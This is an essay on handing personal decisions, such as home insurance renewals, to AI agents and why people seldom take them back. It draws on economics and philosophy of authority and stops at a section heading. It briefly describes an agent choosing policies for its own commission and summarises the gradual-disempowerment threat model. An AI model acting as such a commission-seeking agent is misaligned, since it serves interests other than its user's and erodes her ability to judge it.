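# Step-by-step delegation to AI agents and why decisions are rarely taken back

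## Delegating a decision and taking it back

Delegating a decision means letting someone else make it on one's behalf. Employers delegate to managers, savers to fund managers, and pilots to autopilots, and many couples let one spouse manage their money. People can now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, such as by booking, paying or writing code, as well as answering questions. The principal is the person for whom the decision is made, and the delegate is the human or machine that makes it.

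In a handover, a principal lets a delegate make a kind of decision from then on. The principal reverses this with a take-back and resumes making that kind of decision. One argument about AI agents is that handovers accumulate while take-backs remain rare, so a person with a good reason for each handover still ends up deciding almost nothing. Testing this argument requires being clear about what it means to hand over a decision, because people can hand over more or less of one.

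### Four degrees of delegation

A homeowner can delegate the yearly renewal of her home insurance to different degrees. At the lowest, the delegate carries out a choice she has made. She reads the quotes, picks a policy, and tells the delegate to fill in the forms and pay. A delegate that proposes options collects quotes, drops those that look unsuitable, and gives her three to pick from. A delegate that chooses subject to veto selects a policy itself and asks her to tap "approve" before it buys. A delegate that chooses without review buys the policy without asking, and she finds out who her new insurer is only if she reads her bank statement.

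In the first two arrangements, the homeowner still chooses, although a shortlist of three already limits her options. She has handed over the decision once the delegate chooses and she can at most object.

Engineers have long graded automation in a similar way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. ARC takes its own five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the role that the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a password or a signature for something consequential, and an observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency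 off-switch. These roles do not exactly match the four degrees, because they describe how a product works during a task, while the degrees describe an arrangement for one kind of decision. The same homeowner may want a shortlist of insurers but no questions about groceries.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish between what an agent's tools allow it to do and how independently it works. An agent with access to a bank account may still ask its user before every step, and a program that runs unattended all day may only be able to do arithmetic. An agent's ability to buy a policy therefore doesn't show that its user has delegated the choice of policy.

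### What personal agents can do in late 2026

Insurers opened their sales channels to AI in the second half of 2026. In August, Plymouth Rock began offering home insurance quotes through a conversation with ChatGPT, as Insurance Journal reported in *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026). In October, the home insurer Kin let ChatGPT obtain quotes on a homeowner's behalf, according to Recamara's *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (2026). Kin used WebMCP, a proposed standard by which websites offer tools directly to AI agents. Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes* describes an app that only proposes options. It compares policies from several insurers inside ChatGPT, and the customer then buys on Nsure's own website.

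Other firms go further. *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that two insurance marketplaces, The Zebra and Insurify, now let personal agents compare quotes, and that Buddy lets agents get quotes, pay and bind cover (put it into force), though only in early access. Lemonade (2026), another insurer, listed support for personal agents as "coming soon" in November.

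Outside insurance, the best-known example is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse shops, sends emails and plans trips (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent*, 2026), and also makes bookings and negotiates (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). It draws up a plan for each request and proceeds once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks for actions the user has not approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). For many errands, this means that Muse makes the choice and the user can veto it. Ten days after launch, Muse had passed ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store (PYMNTS, *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout*, 2026).

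What an agent can do still depends on the access that retailers and users give it. Amazon blocks outside agents, and other retailers set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Consumers also limit access and "hand over control one key at a time", according to Webster's *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (2026). PYMNTS found that 49% of interested consumers say they would let an assistant handle both routine purchases and large ones that take research. That figure excludes uninterested consumers, and it measures what people say they would allow, not how closely they supervise the agents they already have.

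### Formal and real authority

Most of these products leave the final decision to the user. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a paper on firms, distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, overruling him without studying the proposal will probably make matters worse, so she approves it. A boss with too many decisions to review ends up approving many proposals that she would have rejected had she studied them.

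The model behind this is small enough to work through. The principal learns what the options are really worth with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she spends, and the delegate learns it with probability *e*. The principal's best option is worth *B* to her. If the delegate's favourite goes through instead, she can expect α*B*, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff when she keeps formal authority is

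*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks for herself. The second covers those in which she is not, the delegate is, and she approves what it proposes.

Invented numbers show how the formula applies to the homeowner. One policy would save her $100, another would save her nothing, and the rest would leave her worse off, so she will not pick blindly. She finds the time to study the market in one year out of ten (*E* = 0.1). The delegate manages to study it nine times out of ten (*e* = 0.9). In 80% of cases, the policy it prefers is the one that suits her (α = 0.8), perhaps because it earns commission on some of the others.

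In 100 such renewals, she is informed in 10 and gets the policy she wants. In 81 she is uninformed and approves the delegate's proposal, and in the other 9 neither of them is informed and they buy nothing. About 16 of the 81 approved policies are the wrong one for her. She keeps her veto in all 100 cases but overrules the delegate only about twice, because that happens only when both are informed and disagree. Approving while uninformed is still reasonable, because it is worth $80 on average and refusing is worth nothing.

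A better delegate weakens her motive to check. In the model, she should keep studying the market until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. With the numbers above, each additional percentage point in her chance of being informed is worth 28 cents. If the delegate's success rate rises to 99% and the agreement of interests to 95%, the same percentage point is worth 6 cents. She will check less and decide less, but this loss of control will also harm her less, because the proposals she accepts without checking are now mostly right.

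Aghion and Tirole add two pressures that also apply to people who use AI agents. The first is the span of control, the number of subordinates under one boss. In their model, the burden of supervision depends on the total attention she gives to all of them, so a homeowner whose agents also handle flights, broadband and groceries has less attention left for insurance. The second is urgency. The sooner a proposal loses its value, the less time it is worth spending on checking it, and a quote that expires on Friday may not be checked at all. Among the open problems in designing agents that ask for approval, Feng and colleagues list how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping".

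Not all of the theory carries over from firms to software. Much of the paper is about initiative. Human subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect the boss to leave them alone, which gives her a reason to stay overloaded on purpose. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent would work less hard because its user keeps overruling it. The rubber-stamping result doesn't depend on this effect, but it does require the delegate's proposals to be better than doing nothing on average. If one of the possible proposals would seriously harm the principal, and the delegate can supply facts she can verify, then even an uninformed principal can use her veto well by refusing to sign until she has seen evidence that rules out the harmful option.

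### What counts as a take-back

A principal takes a decision back when, after handing it over, she again makes the choice herself when that kind of decision comes up. She may still use the delegate for errands or shortlists. If the homeowner had let an agent choose her insurance and now compares the policies and picks one herself, she has taken the decision back, even if the agent still fills in the forms. If she only asks to see the agent's choice before it buys, she has gained a veto and supervises the agent more closely, but using that veto doesn't take the decision back, because the agent still does the choosing.

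Some acts are easy to mistake for taking a decision back. The most common is correcting a single output. The homeowner rejects this year's policy because it excludes flood damage, but next year the agent chooses again. Another is switching to a different delegate. Someone who replaces Muse with a rival, or with a brother-in-law who knows about insurance, may have excellent reasons, but they decide no more than before.

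Pausing is the trickiest of the three, because it takes a decision back only if the principal makes that decision when it next falls due. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Different parties can hold these two powers, as when a vendor runs the agent and a customer holds the mandate. A vendor's outage then stops the agent without returning any decision to the customer. Switching off a permission may not return a decision either. OpenAI's help page *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains how to turn off the tools that websites offer to ChatGPT, but a user who does so and then lets the old insurance policy renew automatically has left the decision to the insurer.

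Reversing something an agent has done is different from ending the arrangement under which it acts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) rates tasks by reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo their effects. Drafting an email is harmless, for example, while sending one can't be undone. Yet a person whose agent sent an email last week can go back to writing their own tomorrow. With insurance it may be the other way round. Cancelling one policy can be simple, while resuming the yearly comparison means relearning a market that the homeowner has ignored for five years.

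Aghion and Tirole include such costs in what they call contingent delegation, where the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards. Because stepping in is costly, she does so when the loss is large and lets smaller losses pass, even when she knows about them. Their examples of regaining authority include impeaching a president and taking over a company, both of which are expensive and uncommon. By the same logic, a principal may see that she would choose better than her delegate and still leave things as they are.

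### What "rarely" would mean

The simplest measure divides the number of take-backs by the number of handovers. Suppose that 1,000 people let an agent choose their insurance and that 50 of them have resumed choosing five years later. The take-back rate is 5%, which sounds low. But if the agent served 940 of them well, only 60 had a reason to resume, and most of those did. If 500 had a reason, only a tenth of them resumed. A second measure, which bears more directly on whether people get stuck, therefore divides take-backs by the number of occasions when the principal had reason to take the decision back. A principal has such a reason when she would do better, by her own standards, to make the decision herself, leaving aside the trouble of resuming. If the definition included that trouble, a high enough barrier would mean that nobody had a reason to take anything back, and the record would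 look perfect.

The second measure is much harder to obtain. In the worked example, the homeowner approved 16 wrong policies without knowing it, so she would not report any of them in a survey asking whether she had ever had cause for complaint. Counting how often principals overrule their delegates would not solve the problem. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as one way to measure real authority, but they warn of self-censorship. A subordinate who expects a refusal does not make the proposal, so a boss with firm control may have little to overrule. They also note that a well-informed boss may deliberately not intervene in small matters, which looks the same in the record as approving proposals without checking them.

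Observers can see whether someone has taken back a decision only when it next comes up, which happens within days for groceries and within a year for home insurance. Anyone who handed a yearly renewal to an agent in September 2026 will not face that choice again until September 2027.

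## From reasonable steps to deciding nothing

Until more of those renewals come round, the claim that people will end up deciding almost nothing rests mostly on an argument:

1. Each handover is reasonable when the principal makes it.
2. Reasons for further handovers keep arriving.
3. A handover makes taking the decision back costlier, or makes the principal want it back less.
4. Nothing regularly prompts her to review the arrangement.
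5. So the delegated share of her decisions grows until she makes hardly any herself.

This kind of process is a delegation ratchet, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. People keep handing over decisions, and each handover makes its own reversal, or later reversals, less likely. The homeowner might start by letting an agent choose her insurance because it can compare forty policies while she is at work. The agent does well and already has her bank details, so she lets it choose her broadband too, and then her electricity. The insurance policy renews every year without anyone asking her about it. After three years, she no longer remembers what a reasonable deductible is, and the agent has information about her house that she has never written down.

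The story is plausible, but the conclusion also depends on how quickly she hands decisions over and takes them back. Suppose that each year she hands over a tenth of the kinds of decision she still makes, and takes back a hundredth of those she has handed over. The share she delegates rises until the two flows balance, at about 91%. If she takes back a twentieth each year instead, the share levels off at two-thirds. It gets close to 100% only if she takes decisions back less often as she hands more over, and if her reasons for delegating extend even to the decisions she most likes making.

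The share of decisions a person delegates is also a crude measure, because it gives choosing toothpaste the same weight as buying a house. Someone who has delegated 95 of 100 kinds of decision, but kept the five that concern her work, her family and where she lives, still decides a great deal about her life.

### Why simple addition does not give a bad result

Delegating even a very large share of decisions is not necessarily bad. Showing that it is bad takes more than adding up the steps. It requires explaining how steps that were each worth taking can lead to a result that was not worth having.

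Suppose that each of 100 handovers saves the principal 6 minutes, but she would give up 7 minutes to keep the self-direction she loses by not making the choice herself. All 100 together save her 10 hours, but she values the lost self-direction at 11 hours and 40 minutes, so she ends up 100 minutes worse off. But she is already a minute worse off after the first handover, and she will refuse it if she counts both the saving and the loss. If the numbers are reversed, she accepts all 100 and ends up 100 minutes better off.

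When gains and losses simply add up, a bad total means at least one step was bad. So if every handover looks reasonable to her and the result is still bad, she must not be counting some of the loss when she decides. That loss may be too small to notice, or it may fall on her own later choices or on other people.

### Losses too small to notice

The classic example of an unnoticed loss is a thought experiment in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating), and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he can try them all, then he returns to his own and decides whether to go up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*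 (2007) explains, he prefers each setting to the one below it because he gains money and feels no worse. Yet he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, even with the $10 million he would have earned by then. His preferences are circular, and following them one week at a time leads to a result he finds unacceptable.

The homeowner may be in a similar position. She notices the 6 minutes that each handover saves, but she doesn't feel less in charge of her life when an agent starts choosing her broadband. After 100 handovers, the control she has lost outweighs the time she has saved, though she never noticed losing any.

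Some philosophers reply that the self-torturer has made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, deny that every setting can feel exactly like the one before. If that were so and setting 0 were painless, setting 1,000 would be painless too, which contradicts the story. At some point the pain must change, if only in how often he feels it. In their illustration, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 raises the chance of slight discomfort from 18% to 19%, and he can ask whether $10,000 is worth that. People often skip this question because, when two options look similar in one respect, they tend to ignore that respect and choose on the others. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where this shortcut leads.

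If they are right, there is a best place to stop. Budolfson (2024) explains why in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* by comparing the case to pollution. Allowing some pollution benefits society, but beyond a certain level each extra unit does more harm than good. Similarly, each additional $10,000 is worth a little less to the self-torturer than the last, while each additional unit of pain is just as bad, so at some setting the next step stops being worth it. For the homeowner, this would mean there is a best number of handovers, because the early ones rid her of chores and the later ones take away choices she values.

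Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that this solves the general problem. They imagine that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every cigarette then offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so there is no point at which the risk of the next one begins to outweigh its pleasure. Yet many smokers think that the pleasure of a lifetime's smoking isn't worth the disease. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that some goals are vague projects, which no single action completes or ruins. Someone with a memo to write can always surf the web for one more second and still finish, but if she never stops, she won't write it. She has to stop early enough, even though one more second would be pleasant and harmless, but she doesn't have to plan the exact moment.

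Running one's own life looks like a vague project too. It requires making some decisions, but no particular one is essential. On this view, the homeowner can reasonably turn down a handover that would suit her in order to keep enough decisions, and it may not matter much which ones she keeps.

In *Choosing Well* (2023), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that the self-torturer's circular preferences can be rational. As Budolfson explains, Andreou adds that people also rank categories of outcome, and that it is irrational to end up with a terrible outcome when a great one was available. The self-torturer should therefore stop somewhere in the good range, even though, wherever he stops, he would prefer the next setting.

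Other philosophers, such as Michael Bratman, recommend making a plan and sticking to it unless the plan turns out to be flawed. Budolfson objects that nobody at setting 0 can know where to stop, because they have never lived with that much pain or that much money. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have gone too far, and then stopping.

This advice suits the homeowner in one way, because she can go back, though she would have to give something up, and the self-torturer can't. But he can compare all the settings every week, while she has no easy way to compare her life now with one in which she still ran her own affairs, so she may not be able to tell that she has gone too far.

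### Losses that fall on later choices

A principal can also notice everything she loses today by handing over a decision and still end up worse off, because the handover changes the choices she faces later. Suppose the homeowner makes 100 decisions a year. Each takes her 6 minutes, and making it herself is worth 7 minutes of her time, so she gains the equivalent of 100 minutes over the year. In one hectic month, her time is worth twice as much as usual, and she hands over the ten decisions that fall in it. With each handover she saves time worth 12 ordinary minutes and gives up a benefit worth 7, so she gains the equivalent of 50 ordinary minutes in all.

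But she gets out of practice, and each decision now takes her 8 minutes instead of 6. Making one herself is worth only 7 minutes to her, so she is right to hand over the other 90 too, and for the same reason she doesn't take back the first ten. She now loses the 100 minutes she used to gain each year by deciding for herself, in return for a one-time gain of 50 minutes.

She could still get back into practice. If that took a year of 8-minute decisions, she would lose 100 minutes that year and gain them back the next. So the outcome depends partly on how quickly skills fade and return, and partly on how she weighs a nuisance now against a benefit later. People often weigh these badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement but, each time she could save, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. The homeowner could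 put off her year of practice in the same way, always meaning to start after the next renewal.

One remedy in the encyclopedia is to make the plan harder to abandon. The saver joins a scheme at work that pays part of her salary into a retirement fund, requires a month's notice to leave and penalises withdrawals. The homeowner could similarly promise a friend that she will choose her own policy every third year. But the saver's remedy also hands over a decision, since she no longer makes the monthly choice she kept getting wrong. The weakness that keeps some people from taking decisions back can therefore also be a good reason to delegate.

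### Losses that fall on other people

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his example of 100 consumers whose individual choices together cause the market to produce a large change. The same 100 people might have voted against that change if asked directly. Kahn writes that each consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his ...".

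Using the earlier numbers, suppose an insurer has 100 customers who use its telephone line, and each saves 6 minutes by switching to an agent. Each switch also reduces calls, so the insurer cuts staff, and all 100 customers, including the one who switched, lose 0.07 minutes' worth of service on the day they need to dispute a claim. A customer therefore gains 5.93 minutes from their own switch. But once all 100 have switched, each has saved 6 minutes and lost 7 minutes' worth of service, which leaves them 1 minute worse off than if nobody had switched.

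None of the 100 customers has overlooked anything or given in to temptation. A customer who foresees the whole process and keeps calling still loses the equivalent of 6.93 minutes because the other 99 switch, and she doesn't get the 6 minutes switching would have saved her. She can't prevent the loss alone, but all 100 could prevent it together, for example through a rule that insurers must keep their telephone lines staffed. Other people's handovers can therefore make it harder for someone to take a decision back, or even to keep making one she never handed over.

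### Slippery slopes, lock-in and gradual disempowerment

A delegation ratchet resembles a slippery slope, except that the same person takes every step and approves of each one when she takes it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), which is about law and politics, defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later bring about one that you oppose. A slippery slope also doesn't have to be hard to reverse. Legislators might move from one law to the next and still be able to repeal both easily.

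Volokh's main contribution is to replace the metaphor with a list of mechanisms. His running example is the worry that registering guns could lead to confiscating them. Registration might change people's attitudes, so that they come to see owning a gun as a privilege. It might be one of several changes that each seem too small to fight. It might give campaigners momentum, or put people off buying guns and so shrink the group that would vote against confiscation. It might also make confiscation cheaper, because the police would know which houses to search, and the register might give them legal grounds to do so. Volokh finds only the cost and legal mechanisms fairly plausible here.

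Several of these mechanisms could also affect a single person. Once an agent has her payment details and a record of her habits, the next handover takes less effort. She may ignore changes that seem too small to think about. A handover can also change what looks moderate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* gives the example of handgun bans, where banning all handguns can seem like a middle option once small, cheap ones are banned. Similarly, someone who already approves whatever her agent proposes may see little difference in letting it buy without asking. The mechanisms that depend on votes and campaigns have no obvious counterpart in one person's life.

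Volokh also points out that a first step can make a second less likely. If the first insurance policy an agent chooses leaves the homeowner without flood cover, she may never let it handle her electricity contract. He expects slippery slopes to be rare among people who are fully rational and have unlimited time, but people who delegate are usually short of time.

Technological lock-in occurs when people keep using a technology even though a better one is available, because switching would take too much money or effort or because everyone else uses it. It differs from a delegation ratchet in that it concerns which tool people use, not who decides. A writer may be unable to switch word processors and still choose every word herself. Someone who switches to a new AI agent every month may still let the agents make all the decisions.

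*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work and think for them. If AI systems take over that work, the need disappears. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Each system also affects the others, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over society for good in this way, even without a sudden takeover by AI.

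Competition is the main driver of gradual disempowerment. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that lets AI systems decide, so it has a reason to keep handing over decisions even if its managers would rather not. Households are under much less pressure, because a homeowner who insists on comparing policies herself may waste an afternoon but has no competitors to lose out to.

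Either process could happen without the other. A worker whose job disappears loses influence without having delegated anything, and people could delegate most of their private decisions to loyal agents in a country where voters still control the government. The two processes overlap in consumer choice, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the ways people steer the economy. When agents choose what people buy, people do less of the steering themselves.

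### When deferring may be no loss

The argument so far assumes that a principal loses something when she stops deciding. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a reason to doubt this. In his view, as Owens summarises it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, letting someone else decide for you can make you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Raz calls this the service conception of authority in *The Problem of Authority*, because an authority has to serve the reasons that people already have.

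Raz's theory concerns authorities that issue commands and impose duties, such as governments, and an AI agent doesn't normally give its user orders. But *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes a passage in which Raz compares following an authority with taking advice or using a technical device. In each case, Raz argues, people still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement to decide whom or what to follow. This is also an answer to the philosopher Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, as *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) explains. Raz replies that autonomy doesn't mean deciding every issue for oneself, and that recognising that someone else would decide better is one way of using it well.

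Applied to AI agents, this is a serious objection to the idea that a delegation ratchet does harm. If an agent chooses better than the homeowner by her own standards, each handover helps her act on her own reasons, and 100 handovers help her more than one. She might decide almost nothing and still live much as she would have chosen to, with fewer mistakes.

The objection applies only to delegates that meet Raz's conditions. Kirby explains that under one of these conditions, the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the person. An agent that picks policies for the commission they pay fails this condition, even if its choices often happen to suit her.

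In his later work, Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They need not have investigated, but they would have to be able to find out through an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, and argues that without a requirement like this Raz can't claim that people who defer still rely on their own judgement. The requirement matters for a delegation ratchet because delegating can weaken people's ability to judge the delegate. After five years away from the insurance market, the homeowner may be unable to tell whether her agent still serves her well. She could guard against this by comparing policies herself every few years, or by paying someone independent to check.

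Raz also accepts that people should make some decisions themselves, even if someone else would make them better. Deferring is right only where acting on the best reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. Kirby calls this the independence condition. It exists mainly to protect autonomy, which for Raz includes shaping what is valuable in one's own life by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. A person may therefore do better to choose her own career than to let an agent find her a more suitable one, but few people have a comparable reason to choose their own home insurance.

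The condition is easy to apply to careers and insurance, because each can be judged by itself. Many other decisions are harder to judge this way. The homeowner's life is no less her own if she lets an agent make any one of them, such as what she cooks tonight, which film she watches or where she goes in August. If she lets it make all of them, she no longer does much to shape her own life. Yet if she considers them one at a time, she may conclude each time that the decision need not be hers.

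Budolfson discusses a version of the self-torturer puzzle with the same difficulty. The man starts at the best setting and gets a single offer to go up one setting. Accepting still seems reasonable, since he gains $10,000 for a difference he can barely detect. Looking at one step alone does not tell him where to stop.

The homeowner can apply Raz's condition one decision at a time only if she also keeps track of how many she has already handed over, because each decision she still makes matters more when few are left. Or she can apply it to a whole group of decisions. She might treat how she spends her free time as a single matter and keep all of it, accepting that an agent would make some of those choices better. She would be wise to settle this early, since people who have delegated for years may be content to decide very little. Raz wouldn't take their contentment as proof that they had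 chosen well, because he holds that what people have reason to do doesn't generally depend on what they believe.

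## Comparative advantage and ever wider delegation

The first two premises of the ratchet argument are that each handover is reasonable when the principal makes it, and that she keeps having new reasons to hand over more. Both depend on which decisions are worth her own time. Economists approach this question through comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least value in other work by doing a task has the comparative advantage in it, even if someone else would do it faster.

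### Insurance and presents

Suppose the homeowner needs 60 minutes to choose an insurance policy and 20 to choose a present for a friend. An agent needs 1 minute for the policy and 2 for the present, and chooses as well as she does. It is faster at both, but its advantage is much larger in insurance, where each minute it works saves her 60 minutes, compared with 10 for presents.

This month she has four policies to renew and four presents to buy, and her plan gives her 4 minutes of agent time. If the agent renews the policies, it finishes all four and she spends 80 minutes on the presents. If it buys the presents, it finishes only two, and she spends 280 minutes on the other two and the policies. She should buy the presents herself, although the agent is ten times faster at choosing them.

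With 12 minutes, the agent can do all eight tasks. She still has a comparative advantage in presents, because the ratios haven't changed. But the agent no longer has to leave a policy undone to choose a present, so her advantage is no longer a reason for her to do any of the tasks herself.

The same thing happens if she pays for agent time by the minute and the price falls. If her own time is worth $30 an hour, she gains by handing over a policy once an agent minute costs less than $30, and a present once it costs less than $5. If the price starts just under $30 and halves every year, the presents will be worth handing over within three years, even if the agent never gets better at choosing them.

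More generally, she gains by handing over a decision when

*wT* > *pt* + *d* + *v*.

Here *T* is the number of minutes she saves by handing over the decision, and *w* is what each minute is worth to her. The agent takes *t* minutes at a price of *p* per minute. *d* is her expected loss if the agent chooses worse than she would, and *v* is what making the decision herself is worth to her. When *p* is close to zero, the agent's speed no longer matters, and neither does comparative advantage. She then keeps a decision only if she is sufficiently better at it or sufficiently attached to it. If the agent chooses presents as well as she does, she keeps that decision only if choosing a present is worth more than $10 to her. It may well be, since a friend values a present partly because she chose it.

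### Will agent time become nearly free?

Economists disagree about this limit, though mostly with jobs in mind. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do all work if they have enough of it. Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic on economics, separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He includes energy, logistics and decision making among the possible bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges among his examples of supplementary work.

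In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, under which people and computers should specialise. Restrepo replies that any bottleneck work left to people alone would stay fixed while the rest expanded, and would hold everything back. He adds that the classic two-country example requires only one country to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods, much as the homeowner's agent does once it has 12 minutes.

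Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes the opposite case. Suppose some computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of engineering, it should be used for that, and the human doctor should see the patient. The post argues that this remains true as computing gets cheaper, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable things for AI to do. But the argument holds only if something limits AI and not people, such as a shortage of chips. If the limit is energy, which people also need, the owners of AI systems could outbid them for it.

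People may also keep jobs because their labor is cheap. Restrepo expects some supplementary work to stay human because replacing the workers wouldn't be worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) summed this up as most jobs not being important enough to automate. In a simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers keep their jobs after AI firms enter the market, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that it will still pay for decades to employ people for tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

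These obstacles protect private decisions less than they protect jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work could stay human for a long time, because seeing and moving take far more computing power than logic does. Comparing insurance policies is much closer to logic. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for an agent also pays nothing extra for the next decision, up to the plan's limit, regardless of what the computing power could have earned elsewhere.

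A better reason for doubt is that cheap agents could lower the homeowner's wage. In Restrepo's model, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose she earns exactly that, and an agent needs *n* minutes to do an hour of her job. The 20 minutes she spends on a present are then worth *n*/3 agent minutes, but an agent needs only 2 minutes for the same task. So she should hand over the presents if *n* is more than 6 and keep them if it is less, whatever an agent minute costs. Comparative advantage matters again because her wage falls along with the price of agents.

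How far wages would fall is also in dispute. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues are less sure that workers would gain, and Econlib, which otherwise defends comparative advantage, concedes that very cheap computing would lower the floor under wages. People also value free time for reasons unrelated to wages, so many would still want to hand off chores.

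### When doing it oneself is part of the value

Even if agents cost nothing, people would keep the decisions they most want to make. Economists have studied a related exception, in which customers want a human to do the work. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a human took part. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which would lose its point without human struggle. They add that people who have met their basic needs may want to work for the sake of creating or learning, and that full automation would get in their way.

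Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives weight to the exception but predicts that it will shrink, because enjoying human work takes time. Suppose an hour with a human performer gives you 1 unit of enjoyment and an hour with machine-made entertainment gives you *M*. If you spend a share *L* of your time on the performer, your average enjoyment per hour is (1 − *L*)*M* + *L*. Once *M* is greater than 1, the best choice of *L* is zero, even if the performer charges nothing and is as good as ever.

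The essay is about buying other people's work, but its reasoning also applies to decisions, because making them takes time. Suppose choosing a friend's present herself is worth $15 to the homeowner, and the best other use of the 20 minutes it takes is worth $10. She chooses the present herself. If she later finds a use for those 20 minutes that is worth $20, she delegates the choice, even though she enjoys choosing presents as much as before. The reasoning works less well for a decision like whom to marry, which few people would say they were too busy to make.

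*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists roles in which people still matter, including checking what agents produce and telling them what to aim for. It ranks checking as the most vulnerable to replacement and setting aims as somewhat safer, though it considers human advantage precarious in general. The homeowner would set the aim by deciding how much risk she is comfortable with, and would leave the choice of policy to the agent.

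### Why the range keeps widening

Better agents, lower prices and bundling create new reasons to delegate. A better agent reduces *d*, so a decision that was too risky to hand over last year may be safe this year. Lower prices reduce *p*. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, and more efficient hardware added another 45-fold gain. They expect hardware to improve more slowly from now on. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that analysis, design and prediction will become very cheap to produce while human time stays scarce, a combination that favours delegation.

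Bundling means that one handover makes another more worthwhile. Suppose the homeowner needs 10 minutes to choose a train for a weekend away. A new agent would need a 12-minute briefing on when she is free, whom she is visiting and when she has to be back, so she is better off choosing the train herself. But an agent that already runs her calendar has most of this information, so she can brief it in one minute and save nine.

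People seem to want agents that connect different parts of their lives. In Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues' survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), one respondent wanted help with commuting that took account of traffic, weather and "my schedule". In about 16% of the codable written answers, respondents asked for an agent that adapts to their preferences, history or situation.

Bundling has limits, however. Knowing someone's calendar helps a lot with booking trains but very little with choosing a mortgage, so handovers may spread through a group of related decisions and then stop. Taking back one decision can also lead to taking back others. If the homeowner takes back her calendar and cuts off the agent's access to it, briefing the agent about each trip takes 12 minutes again, which gives her a reason to take back her travel too.

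### What people will give up for control

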